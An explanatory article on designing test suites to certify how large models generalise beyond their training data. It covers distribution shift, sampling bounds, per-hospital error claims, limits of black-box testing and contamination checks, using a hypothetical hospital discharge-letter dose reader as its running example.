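# Designing test suites to certify how large models generalise beyond their training data

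## What it means to test a model on unfamiliar inputs

A machine-learning model learns from examples. Its developers feed it inputs, compare its outputs with the answers they want, and adjust the numbers inside it until the two agree often enough. People then use the model on inputs that were not among the examples. A model *generalises* when what it learnt carries over to these new inputs, and a test of generalisation measures how much carries over.

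For decades the standard test was the random split, in which developers shuffle one collection of data, train a model on most of it and score the model on the rest. The score is a fair forecast of later performance as long as future inputs come from the same source as the collection. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) reviews three mathematical theories of generalisation, all of which deal with new data that resemble the training data. One of them, the "probably approximately correct" framework, concerns whether a model fitted to a random sample will usually make few errors on more data from the same source. Since the paper reports that theory covers very little about data from other sources and offers no general guarantee, performance on such data has to be tested.

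Large language models make the testing harder because they often learn in two stages. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text (pretraining), then adjust it on a much smaller set of examples for a particular job (fine-tuning). An input can appear in the data for one stage but not the other.

### A dose reader for forty hospitals

Suppose a company has built an assistant that reports the dose of each medicine in a discharge letter, the summary a hospital writes when a patient goes home. The company developed the assistant on letters from a few hospitals and now wants to sell it to 40 others, none of which supplied development data. It promises that the assistant will report a wrong dose for at most 1% of letters.

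*Certifying* the assistant means supporting that claim about a stated target population, with a stated error margin, confidence level and set of assumptions. The *target population* is all the inputs the claim covers, together with how often each occurs. Here, it is all the letters the 40 hospitals will run through the assistant. If one hospital writes a quarter of the letters, its letters get a quarter of the weight in the overall error rate.

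A test score measures a model's performance on the questions in the test, but certification also covers questions outside it. NIST's *New Report*, released by the US standards agency in February 2026, separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

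Each hospital is an *environment*, one source of inputs with its own distribution. In *Customizing Open-Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction across Heterogeneous EHR Systems*, Fei, Turali and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-source models on a real task similar to the dose reader's. The models extracted prescription details from the records of five American clinics treating opioid addiction. The best model overall, Qwen2.5-32B, returned a usable record for 96 to 97% of prescriptions at clinics B, C and D, but only 52% at clinic E. Its overall figure was still 93.4%, because clinic E supplied only 426 of the 10,369 records. Qwen3-32B returned usable records for 94% of prescriptions at clinic E but only 60% at clinic C. The clinic where performance was weakest therefore depended on the model, and nobody could have identified it from the records alone.

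### In and out of distribution

A *distribution* is a set of possible inputs together with how often each one occurs. An input is *in-distribution* relative to a named body of training or development data if it comes from the same source as that data, and *out-of-distribution* if it does not. The label therefore depends on which data the input is compared with. A letter from one of the 40 hospitals is out-of-distribution relative to the company's development letters, but it may be either relative to the pretraining text, and the company probably cannot find out which.

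Not all researchers use the terms this way. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that even ordinary test images force a model to extrapolate, so strictly speaking only the training items are unambiguously in-distribution. It also describes a definition under which a set of images counts as out-of-distribution when the model's accuracy on it drops below a chosen threshold. That definition is useless to a certifier because it rules out in advance the result the company hopes for, which is good performance on out-of-distribution letters. Defining the term by source leaves that result possible.

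An input's source is not always easy to establish either. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that true out-of-distribution data are hard to define for massively pretrained models. To create a clear case, the researchers used a model trained from scratch on machine-written children's stories, in which they expected no typing errors, and added typing errors to the test stories. A company that starts from somebody else's pretrained model cannot create a clear case this way.

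Models usually score lower on data from a source other than the one they were developed on, though the size of the drop varies a lot. In *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, a model fine-tuned at a Swiss hospital had a macro-F1 of 0.92 there and 0.88 on American discharge summaries. (Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed and false findings, and weights every category equally.) *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* reports drops between two sets of Spanish-language records that range from 0.02 for one model to 0.16 for another, with smaller drops generally seen in the larger models.

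However, comparing scores across two hospitals measures difficulty as well as unfamiliarity, so a drop like that can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* compares patient messages from one hospital's app with messages from a nationwide web platform. A classifier trained on the app's messages scored 9.8 percentage points lower on the platform's messages. Two language models with no training on the task dropped by about 20 points. Neither had learned the task from the app's messages, so the likelier explanation for their drop is that the platform's messages were harder or fitted the answer categories less well.

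### Three kinds of shift

The training data have a joint distribution p(x, y) over inputs *x* and their right answers *y*. The data in use have another, q(x, y), and a *shift* is any difference between the two. It helps to split the joint distribution into parts and ask which part changed.

**The inputs change.** The development hospitals listed medicines in prose, but a new hospital lists them in a table with abbreviated headings. A pharmacist would read the same dose from either. The distribution of inputs p(x) has changed, but the rule p(y∣x), which gives the right answer for each input, has not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a simple example in which a model learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons.

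**The frequency of answers changes.** One of the 40 hospitals specialises in rheumatology and sends home ten times as many patients on weekly methotrexate. Its letters for weekly doses look the same as those from other hospitals, so p(x∣y) is unchanged, but the answer "once a week" is far more common. Suppose the assistant reads unclear wording as "daily", because that was nearly always right in the development letters. It will now mistake weekly doses for daily ones ten times as often. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the same textbook, recommends treating a shift this way when the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Dose letters fit this description well because the doctor decides the dose and then writes it down.

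The rule linking inputs to correct answers can change, so the same text can need a different answer in a new setting. Suppose a patient receives a letter with instructions to take 1 ml of oral morphine solution, with no strength given. The dose is 2 mg if the hospital's pharmacy stocks the ordinary solution and 20 mg, ten times as much, if it stocks the concentrate.

The last case is awkward to test because a model can't get the right answer from the letter alone, however well it reads it. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, give the example of "it doesn't run", a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. They note that when the same input has contradictory answers in training and testing, it is unclear what good generalisation would be. A common fix is to add the missing context to the input. If the company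 attaches each pharmacy's stock list to the letter, the morphine problem becomes a shift in the inputs, which a model has some chance of handling.

The names for these shifts are inconsistent, and "label shift" is especially confusing. It usually means a change in how often each answer occurs, as in the table of formulas in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls this prior probability shift. Hupkes and colleagues' GenBench classification, however, uses "label shift" for a change in the rule relating inputs to answers.

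| What changes | From training to use | Usual name | Name in GenBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | p(x) p(y∣x) → q(x) p(y∣x) | covariate shift | covariate shift |
| The frequency of answers | p(x∣y) p(y) → p(x∣y) q(y) | label shift, prior probability shift | no separate type |
| The rule | p(x) p(y∣x) → p(x) q(y∣x) | concept shift | label shift |

A real hospital will often differ in several of these ways at once. GenBench also has a type for some of these combinations, "full shift", in which both the inputs and the rule change.

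### Several questions under one name

The GenBench review covers 449 papers and 619 experiments on language models and other language-processing systems. It sorts them by why the researchers ran the test, what type of generalisation they were after, what kind of shift they used, where the shift came from, and which stages of training and testing it fell between. The types alone show how much the one word has to cover. Put to the dose reader, they would be:

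- *Compositional:* can it handle a known drug and a known schedule in a combination it has never met?
- *Structural:* can it cope with an unfamiliar grammatical construction?
- *Across tasks:* can it also list allergies?
- *Across languages:* can it read a letter in French?
- *Across domains:* can it read letters from another hospital or another specialty?
- *Robustness:* has it learnt the task, or a shortcut?

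A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. If the development hospitals always put the dose straight after the drug's name, a model that reports the first number after the name is using a shortcut, and it will score very well on a random split.

The company's promise is mostly about how the model performs in new domains. Success on the other questions may be encouraging, but it does not measure error rates in 40 new hospitals. Researchers are not always careful about this. Hupkes and colleagues found that more than 20% of the studies they classed as having a practical motivation used artificially split or wholly artificial data, and they ask how much such results can tell us about models in practical use.

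How much control the tester has depends on where the shift comes from. The shift may occur naturally, as when the company tests on real letters from a hospital that had no part in development. The tester may create it by splitting natural data, for instance by reserving every letter with more than ten medicines for the test. The tester may generate either the training or the test data, for instance by writing new letters with some chosen property to test a model trained on real ones. Or both sets may be artificial, as when templates produce all the letters.

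The tester gains control along that sequence but tends to lose realism. With templates, the tester knows exactly what differs between training and test but can't be sure that any hospital writes such letters. Letters from a natural shift are real, but they differ from the development letters in so many ways that the tester can't tell from a failure what caused it. Nearly half the studies in the review used natural shifts, and 11% used wholly generated data. Very few compared results across sources, so a certifier has to argue case by case whether a score on letters made for the test predicts the score on real ones.

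The review also found a growing share of "assumed shifts", where researchers say they are testing generalisation but never examine how the test data relate to the training data. It attributes this trend to large training corpora, which are often undisclosed. Such corpora carry a risk of *contamination*, the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in training data. A model can score well on a contaminated test by recalling what it memorised, and the score can be mistaken for evidence of generalisation.

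### Choosing the test items

A *targeted probe* is a set of test items built to test one hypothesis about how the model reaches its answers. Suppose the hypothesis is that the dose reader reports the first number after the drug's name. A tester writes "methotrexate 10 mg once weekly, as four 2.5 mg tablets" and "methotrexate, four 2.5 mg tablets (10 mg) once weekly". The right answer to both is 10 mg a week, but a dose reader that relies on the shortcut gets only the first right. Hypotheses can come from known failures. Fei and colleagues found that their models often mishandled injections given monthly or weekly, and sometimes misread a mass such as "250 g" as a count of 250 a day.

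A *broad sample* consists of test items drawn from realistic inputs by a stated rule, with no hypothesis about where the model fails. A typical item is a letter picked at random from one hospital's March output that lists three common medicines, all clearly written. Most of the sample will be this routine, and it should be, because most of the target population is routine and leaving those letters out would misstate the error rate.

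An *adversarially selected input* is one that somebody keeps or constructs because some model gets it wrong. For example, a tester rewords letters until an earlier version of the assistant makes a mistake. Given "bisoprolol 5 mg stopped on admission, restart Monday at half", it answers 5 mg instead of 2.5 mg. The tester adds the letter to the test set because of that failure.

Any of these letters could appear in any of the sets. A hospital might have written the bisoprolol letter, and the random draw might have picked it. The sets differ in their selection rules, which determine what a failure rate on each set can mean. On the adversarial set, the rate depends largely on how hard the tester searched and which model they searched against.

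### What one hundred tests can find

Software testers face a trade-off between random tests and tests directed at suspected weaknesses, and the same trade-off applies here. Suppose the assistant gets 2% of letters wrong in one tenth of the target population, say the letters with weekly medicines, and makes no errors on the rest. The overall error rate is 0.1 × 2% = 0.2%. The company knows none of this and can check only 100 letters.

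Suppose a model makes errors on 2% of the letters in one tenth of a population and on none of the rest. If testers draw 100 letters at random from the whole population, each has a 0.2% chance of showing an error, and the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18%. If they draw all 100 from the weak tenth, the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If they draw only from another tenth, they will find no errors, however many letters they check.

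| Where the 100 letters come from | Expected errors | Chance of finding at least one | Average error rate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole population, at random | 0.2 | 18% | 0.2% |
| The weak tenth | 2 | 87% | 2% |
| Any other tenth | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Random testing would need about 1,010 letters to reach the same 87%, ten times as many as a tester who knows which tenth to test. A tester who picks one of the ten tenths blindly has a 1-in-10 chance of being right, and so finds an error only 8.7% of the time, which is worse than random testing. Aiming all 100 letters at one tenth beats random testing only if the guess is right more than about 21% of the time. Spreading them evenly, ten to each tenth, gives 18%, the same as random testing.

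Aiming tests at a weak area also distorts the measured error rate. The tester who hit the weak tenth sees errors in about 2% of letters, twice the limit the company promised, while the assistant's true overall rate is only 0.2%. The tester can correct for this by multiplying the error rate in each part of the population by that part's share and adding the results, which here gives 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0% = 0.2%. But the 0% needs separate support. One hundred letters from the weak tenth provide no evidence about the other nine tenths, so on those letters alone the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 90.2%. The shares must also be right. If weekly medicines appear in a fifth of letters rather than a tenth, the overall rate doubles to 0.4%.

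Random testing needs no reweighting, but 82% of the time the company will find no errors in its 100 letters. That result supports only an *error bound*, the highest error rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence. For 100 letters the bound is well above the promised 1%, so the company can't conclude that the error rate is below 1%, let alone zero. The bound is higher still if the letters resemble one another. A hundred letters from one ward's template give the company less information than a hundred from across the 40 hospitals, so their *effective sample size*, the number of independent letters that would carry as much information, is smaller than 100.

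The mix of test items can affect an average score more than anything else does. In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues imagine an agent that reaches its goal in 50 of 100 navigation trials. If it then passes 1,000 more trials in which the goal is right in front of it, its success rate rises to about 95%, though it navigates no better than before. They also describe two self-driving cars with similar success rates. One drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The other copes fairly well in any weather but occasionally crashes, seemingly at random. The dose reader in the calculation is like the first car, because its errors are concentrated in one area that a tester with a good guess can target. If its errors were scattered like the second car's, there would be no weak tenth to target, and a random sample of letters would find them as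 quickly as a targeted one.

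## Stating the claim the tests must support

The company promises that at most 1% of letters will contain a wrong dose. It has to decide exactly what that means before testing, because some versions of the claim can be supported by checking a few hundred letters, while others can't be supported by checking any number of them.

An *average claim* limits the error rate over one population. For example, the assistant returns a wrong dose for at most 1% of all the letters the 40 hospitals run through it. A *per-environment claim* limits the error rate in each of several environments, so the 1% limit has to hold at each hospital separately. A *failure-count claim* limits the number of failures over all possible inputs, however rare the input. For example, the assistant misreads at most 500 of all the letters anybody could write, or none.

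An assistant can satisfy the average claim but badly fail the per-environment claim, because a small hospital has little effect on the average. Clinic E likewise had little effect on the overall figure in Fei and colleagues' test. If the assistant gets 60% of letters wrong at a hospital that writes 1% of them, and 0.4% wrong everywhere else, its overall error rate is still just under 1%.

Average claims are the cheapest to test. If the tester draws letters independently and at random from the population, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured error rate p̂ is far from the true rate p:

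P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here *n* is the number of letters and ε is the margin. For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be no more than 0.05, which takes 738 letters. The formula does not include the size of the population, so a tiny fraction of it is enough for an average claim, provided the tester draws that fraction at random from the population the claim is about. For average claims, this answers the objection by Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026), in *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, that test sets usually contain only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Testers can sometimes use fewer items by choosing them adaptively, as the algorithm in *Cer-Eval* (2025) does. It used 20 to 40% fewer on various benchmarks while keeping a 95% guarantee.

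### Capabilities and task families

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) works out when a finite number of tests can support a claim about a wider range of tasks. It first defines what the tester is trying to find out, separately from the method used to find it out.

A *task* has two parts, a distribution over items and a judge that scores the model's response to each item. A *task family* is the set of all tasks the claim covers. A *capability* is any quantity that depends only on how the model's scores are distributed on those tasks. For the dose reader, each hospital is a task and its letters are the items. The judge compares the assistant's output with a pharmacist's reading and scores each letter 1 if the assistant got any dose wrong and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the hospital's error rate. The 40 error rates together are one capability,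 which Wu and colleagues call the risk profile. The highest of the 40 is another capability, the worst-case risk. If the company adds a hospital, it is asking about a different capability, even though the assistant is the same.

The tester then needs a rule for choosing items and a rule for turning the scores into an estimate. Wu and colleagues let each choice depend on earlier results and let items come from outside the target tasks, so invented letters are allowed. The tester sees only scored responses, not the inside of the model, which makes this *black-box* testing. The method succeeds if, for every model under consideration, its estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. This includes models whose failures occur where the tests are least likely to find them.

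The theory assumes that the tester knows the task family completely. For the dose reader, that means knowing how often each hospital would write each possible letter, which nobody does. The assumption does little harm if the company can draw random letters from every hospital, because the draw reproduces the frequencies without anybody having to know them. It matters much more when the company wants to use one hospital's letters as evidence about another.

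### Testing each hospital separately

Testing a per-environment claim with a separate random sample from each hospital produces 40 estimates, any of which could be wrong by more than its margin of error. If each estimate is within its margin 95% of the time and the estimates are independent, all 40 are within their margins only 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰).

To have 95% confidence in all 40 at once, the tester can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them, leaving 0.125% for each. The chance that at least one estimate is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the total stays within 5%. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

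n ≥ ln(2 × 40 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 1,475.6

or 1,476 letters per hospital, twice the number for a single population. The total is 59,040.

A cleverer method can't do much better if the hospitals have nothing in common. Wu and colleagues prove that *m* unrelated environments can require on the order of m/ε² tests (m/ε² times some constant). Their proof constructs a hard case in which each environment contains a single input, and a separate coin toss decides whether the model's error rate on it is ½ + 2ε or ½ − 2ε. Any estimate within ε of the true rate reveals the result of the toss. Telling the two rates apart takes on the order of 1/ε² tests, and because the tosses are independent, tests in one environment reveal nothing about the others. If the tester runs far fewer than m/ε² tests in total, at least one environment will get too few.

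The same lower bound applies even if the tester estimates only the worst hospital's error rate. Any hospital could be the worst, so the tester has to check them all.

These figures are pessimistic for a good assistant, because the proof uses error rates close to 50%, where results are noisiest, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't take into account that errors are rare. Even if the assistant made no errors in all 59,040 letters, the 5-point margin would leave room for a 5% error rate at any hospital. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take 36,889 letters per hospital, or nearly 1.5 million in all. But the company only needs to show that each rate is below a limit, not to measure it to within a margin on both sides. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, treats claims of this kind as a one-sided test against a threshold. Exact binomial bounds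 suit that test better and need far fewer letters when errors are rare, although the number rises again if the letters resemble one another.

### Sharing one sample among many hospitals

A tester can use what hospitals usually have in common. Suppose every letter is either prose or a table, and how hard each format is for the assistant doesn't depend on which hospital wrote the letter. Hospital A writes mostly prose and hospital B mostly tables. The tester draws one shared sample, half prose and half tables. For each hospital, the tester then weights each letter by its format's share of that hospital's letters divided by its format's share of the sample.

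| Letter type | Share at A | Share at B | Share in sample | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 80% | 20% | 50% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Table | 20% | 80% | 50% | 0.4 | 1.6 |

If the assistant gets 1% of prose letters and 6% of tables wrong, the weighted average is 0.5 × 1.6 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 6% = 2% for A and 5% for B. These are the hospitals' true error rates, and both estimates use every letter in the sample.

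In general, write pᵢ(z) for the probability that environment *i* produces input *z*, and q(z) for the probability that the shared sample does. The weight is pᵢ(z)/q(z). How well this works depends on how uneven the weights are, which the χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures:

χ²(pᵢ‖q) = Σ q(z) · (pᵢ(z)/q(z) − 1)²

It is zero when the environment and the sample have the same distribution, and it grows when the environment often produces inputs that are rare in the sample. Wu and colleagues define the *χ²-radius* of a family of environments as

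V = min over q of the largest χ²(pᵢ‖q)

(Strictly, the definition uses an infimum, because there may be no best q.) The tester chooses the shared sample that minimises the mismatch with the environment it fits worst, and V is that mismatch. For hospitals A and B, the best choice is the half-and-half sample, and V = 0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.36.

Wu and colleagues prove that a number of tests of order

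(1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε²

is enough to estimate the error rate in all *m* environments at once. The quantity 1 + V behaves like the number of distinct environments the tester really has to cover. It is 1 when all the environments are identical and *m* when no two share any inputs, which brings back roughly the cost of testing them separately.

The saving could be large for the dose reader. If prose makes up between 20% and 80% of letters at each of the 40 hospitals, no weight exceeds 1.6, and a version of Hoeffding's inequality for results between 0 and 1.6 gives a total of 3,778 letters instead of 59,040. The theorem itself guarantees a smaller saving, because it has to allow for much larger weights. Its proof splits the sample into blocks, averages the weighted results within each block and takes the median of those averages, so that a few heavily weighted inputs can't ruin the estimate.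 This method takes about 48,000 letters for the 40 hospitals. The theorem's formula is therefore useful for estimating how the required number of letters grows, but not for deciding how many to order.

Some dependence on log *m*, as in the log(m/δ) factor, is unavoidable. Wu and colleagues construct families with V at most 1 that still need on the order of log(m)/ε² tests, even if the tester adapts to the results.

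The method also extends to infinitely many environments, which would matter if the certificate covered hospitals that had not yet signed up. The tester looks for a finite list of distributions such that every environment is close to one of them, meaning that the probability of any event differs by no more than ε/2. The tester then estimates the error rate for each distribution on the list. The company would have to describe in advance the range of hospitals that might join, and the certificate would not cover a new hospital outside that range.

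How far V determines the difficulty is less certain. Wu and colleagues prove that on the order of V/ε² tests are necessary, but only if no environment puts vastly more weight on any input than the shared sample does. To see why they need this condition, suppose 0.5% of one hospital's letters use a layout that appears in only one in eight million letters in the shared sample. Each of those letters would get a weight of 40,000, and χ² for that hospital would be about 200. Yet the layout can't change the hospital's error rate by more than half a point, so a tester working to a 5-point margin could ignore it. Whether a lower bound in terms of V holds without the condition is an open question.

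The more serious difficulty for the company is the table's assumption that letters of one type are equally hard at every hospital. Two hospitals almost never write exactly the same letter, so if we compare individual letters, the hospitals hardly overlap and V is close to its maximum. Sorting letters into types creates overlap only if the assumption holds. If the tables in hospital B's letters use abbreviations that hospital A's don't, the reweighted estimate for B will be wrong, and more letters from A won't correct it. The 3,778 letters therefore support a claim about 40 hospitals only when combined with evidence for the assumption. A modest random sample of letters from each hospital would help to check it.

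### Counting failures over all inputs

The most ambitious claim about generalisation is that a model will work on data from any source. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that this amounts to being right on every input, because if the model gets even one input wrong, a source that produces only that input gives it an error rate of 100%. A claim of unlimited out-of-distribution generalisation is therefore a claim about the number of inputs the model fails on, which must be zero.

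György and colleagues think developers should aim for zero failures in deductive reasoning. Arithmetic and the rules for an insurance payout fix a correct answer for every well-formed input, and the developer of a general-purpose system can't know in advance which inputs people will send. The argument is weaker for discharge letters, because some are too ambiguous to have a right answer. Even where zero failures is the right aim, a tester has to find out whether the model has achieved it.

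Wu and colleagues prove that black-box tests generally can't. They represent the model's failures as a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates that takes *n* bits as input and outputs 1 if the model fails on that input. The tester may make *T* queries and has to estimate the total number of failing inputs to within *M*. If

T · (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²

then no method can do this with a success rate of at least two thirds for every circuit, once the circuits are allowed a modest number of gates.

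For example, a 40-bit input is only five characters of plain text, but there are 2⁴⁰ such inputs, about 1.1 trillion. With a tolerance of M = 500 failures, the condition holds for up to about 275 million queries.

The proof compares a perfect model with one that fails only on a run of 1,001 consecutively numbered inputs, starting at a random place. A coin toss decides which model the tester receives. Even with 275 million queries, the chance of hitting the run is only about one in four. Choosing the queries adaptively doesn't help, because every answer is correct until a query lands in the run, so earlier answers give the tester no reason to change the next query.

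So the tester will usually see a clean record whichever model it is, and must then report a number, but no number is within 500 of both 0 and 1,001. Reporting 500 or fewer after a clean record will be wrong for the faulty model at least three quarters of the time, which is at least three eighths of all cases. Reporting more than 500 will be wrong whenever the model is perfect, which is half of all cases. Either way, the tester is wrong more than a third of the time.

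The tester also cannot dismiss the faulty model as too contrived to exist. Identifying the inputs on which it fails takes only two comparisons, which check that the input is past the start of the run and before the end. A circuit can do this with a number of gates proportional to the length of the input. The theorem holds even if the number of queries exceeds the length of a complete description of the model.

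The same error-free record would be excellent evidence for a claim about the average error rate. If all 2⁴⁰ inputs are equally likely in use, 275 million random queries without an error support a rate below about one in 90 million, at 95% confidence. That bound allows about 12,000 failures among the 1.1 trillion inputs, so the 1,001 failures, roughly one input in a billion, are well within it.

A language model is not a Boolean circuit, and Wu and colleagues say only that they expect similar results for neural networks. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) prove a related result for a simplified version of the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. They ask how many labelled examples it takes to rule out every incorrect model of a given design. If the design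 has room for one more attention head (a component that picks out relevant parts of the input) and six more numbers at each position than the task needs, it allows an exponentially large set of "deceivers", each wrong only within its own block of inputs. The blocks do not overlap, so each example can expose at most one deceiver, and the number of examples needed grows exponentially with input length.

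The number of examples needed depends on how the claim states its tolerance for errors. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis show that a manageable number of well-chosen examples is enough if the claim allows a fixed share of inputs to be wrong. If it allows only a fixed number of wrong inputs, the number of examples needed is again exponential. A fixed share can still include many failures, since 1% of all 40-bit inputs is 11 billion.

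Their experiment shows that hidden failures can also arise without anybody planting them. They trained small Transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct, then ran two checks on them, each using up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. With 10-bit numbers, 10 of the 150 models that passed still made errors on a held-out test set of about 3.1 million items. These ten models made a median of five errors, and no two failed on the same item. Ten well-chosen items would expose all ten, but a random sample would need 3,010,601 items, about 96% of the test set, to have a 95% chance of doing so. The models were small and had a single task, so the experiment can't show how common such failures are in large language models.

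### When a few tests are enough

The impossibility results apply to testers who know almost nothing about how the model might fail. György and colleagues give an example of how much knowing more can help. One rule accepts a pair of numbers if the first is *at least* as large as the second, and another accepts it only if the first is *larger*. The two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal. Random 20-bit numbers are equal about once in a million pairs, so a random test would need about three million pairs for a 95% chance of telling the rules apart. A tester who suspects this confusion can check for it with one pair of equal numbers, but that pair can't rule out mistakes the tester hasn't thought of.

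In rare cases, the structure of the model rules out hidden failures. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which output 1 if an odd number of bits in a fixed selection of the input are 1. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the tester knows that both the right rule and the model's rule are parity functions, the model is either perfect or wrong on half of all inputs, and 20 random tests will miss a faulty one less than once in a million times. This guarantee depends on knowing what kind of function the model computes, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a large language model reading discharge letters. More limited guarantees are sometimes possible, such as a proof that no small change to one particular input will alter the answer.

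The company can therefore promise an average error rate, or an error rate at each hospital if it can get enough test letters from each one. It should not promise a maximum number of misread letters over everything a hospital could write.

### A checklist for the claim

International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of ten members including the United States, Japan and the European Union, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run any tests. For a claim like the company's, that means naming:

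- *The population.* Which hospitals, which kinds of letter and what period does the claim cover, and what does it exclude? Does the 1% apply to all the letters together or to each hospital? If the company reweights a shared sample, it should also state its assumptions about how the hospitals' letters overlap.
- *The unit.* The company counts letters, but it could have counted medicines. An assistant that gets 0.5% of medicines wrong, with the errors scattered independently, gets about 4% of letters with eight medicines wrong.
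- *The success rule.* Is a missing medicine a wrong dose? Is "5 mg" correct if the letter says "5 mg twice daily"? Who decides when pharmacists disagree? The rule should also say how many times the assistant reads each letter and how the results combine, because a model can give different answers to the same question. NIST found that a group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but answered individual questions more consistently in one set than in the other. An assistant that gets one reading in three right fails if a majority of readings must be right, and passes if one is enough.
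- *The margin.* A measured error rate of 0.8% with a margin of half a point does not support a limit of 1%. The company should choose the margin before it sees the results, because the margin largely determines how many letters it needs.
- *The confidence.* The claim should give a percentage and say whether it applies to each hospital's result or to all of them jointly. With 40 hospitals, 95% confidence in each is much weaker than 95% confidence in all.
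- *The model version and settings.* The guidance tells evaluators to record the version, the provider, the prompts, the scoring configuration and the settings used to generate answers. Different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and answers can vary even with the randomness setting at zero. If the company rewrites the prompt after the tests, the results describe a product it no longer sells.

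## Checking that the test inputs are unfamiliar to the model

None of the letters used in development came from the 40 hospitals, but the pretraining text may still include sample letters from teaching websites, summaries from research collections, or a letter that a patient at one of the hospitals posted online. Someone outside the company collected that text from much of the public web, usually without publishing a list of its contents, so the company can't simply look up whether it includes such documents.

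*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which a test can be familiar to a model. In *sample contamination*, the usual sense of contamination, the training data contain the test items themselves or close copies. In *domain contamination*, they contain other items of the same kind, such as sketches of cats when the test uses sketches of dogs.

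Sample contamination spoils the evidence for any claim about future letters, because the letters the hospitals write next year won't be in the training data. Domain contamination doesn't undermine the company's promise, because a model that read thousands of discharge letters during pretraining will still have that advantage at the 40 hospitals. It matters only if the company claims more, for instance that the assistant can handle kinds of document that weren't in its training data.

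### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. Developers often remove training text that shares too many *n-grams* (runs of *n* consecutive words) with a benchmark, according to *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). An n-gram search finds a discharge letter copied word for word but can miss one that was translated or reworded. It would also raise false alarms, because hospitals put the same standard paragraphs in thousands of discharge letters.

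Comparing *embeddings* catches some copies that an n-gram search misses. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent an item, and similar items get similar lists. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, used embeddings to study CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP scored well on sketches and other images that researchers considered out-of-distribution relative to ImageNet, an older collection of mostly photographs. But the version of CLIP in the study had learnt from LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images from the web. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches in one test set, while ImageNet's training images contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%.

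A tester can also measure how close each test item is to its nearest neighbour in the training data, with near-duplicates as the extreme case. CLIP classified 35% of the sketches correctly when the nearest training image was fairly dissimilar, and up to 69% when it was almost identical. This correlation alone doesn't prove that the similar images caused the higher score, because sketches of common objects may be both easier to classify and more likely to have close neighbours.

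The researchers retrained CLIP after removing, for each test sketch, every training image that was more similar to it than the closest image in ImageNet. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to get about 14%. The similar images therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

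### Removing a whole kind of input

The deletion had left most of the other sketches in place. Mayilvahanan and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 and found that at least 6.4% of the images in a training set pruned this way were still "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They labelled thousands of images by hand, trained a classifier to separate renditions from natural images, and used it to extract 57 million natural images. They then trained one CLIP model on these and another on 57 million images drawn at random from the same web collection.

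| Training images (57 million each) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random selection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Removing the whole style reduced CLIP's accuracy on renditions by more than half, whereas removing the closest neighbours had reduced its accuracy on sketches by about a tenth. A test can therefore pass a nearest-neighbour check even though the model has seen a great deal of the same kind of material. The style filter was also imperfect, because the researchers set it so that about 98% of the images it labelled natural would be natural, and more than a million of the 57 million could therefore have been something else.

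In a *leave-one-domain-out split*, the tester keeps one kind of input out of training and uses it for the test. For the dose reader, the tester would leave out each development hospital in turn, fine-tune the assistant on the others and test it on the one left out.

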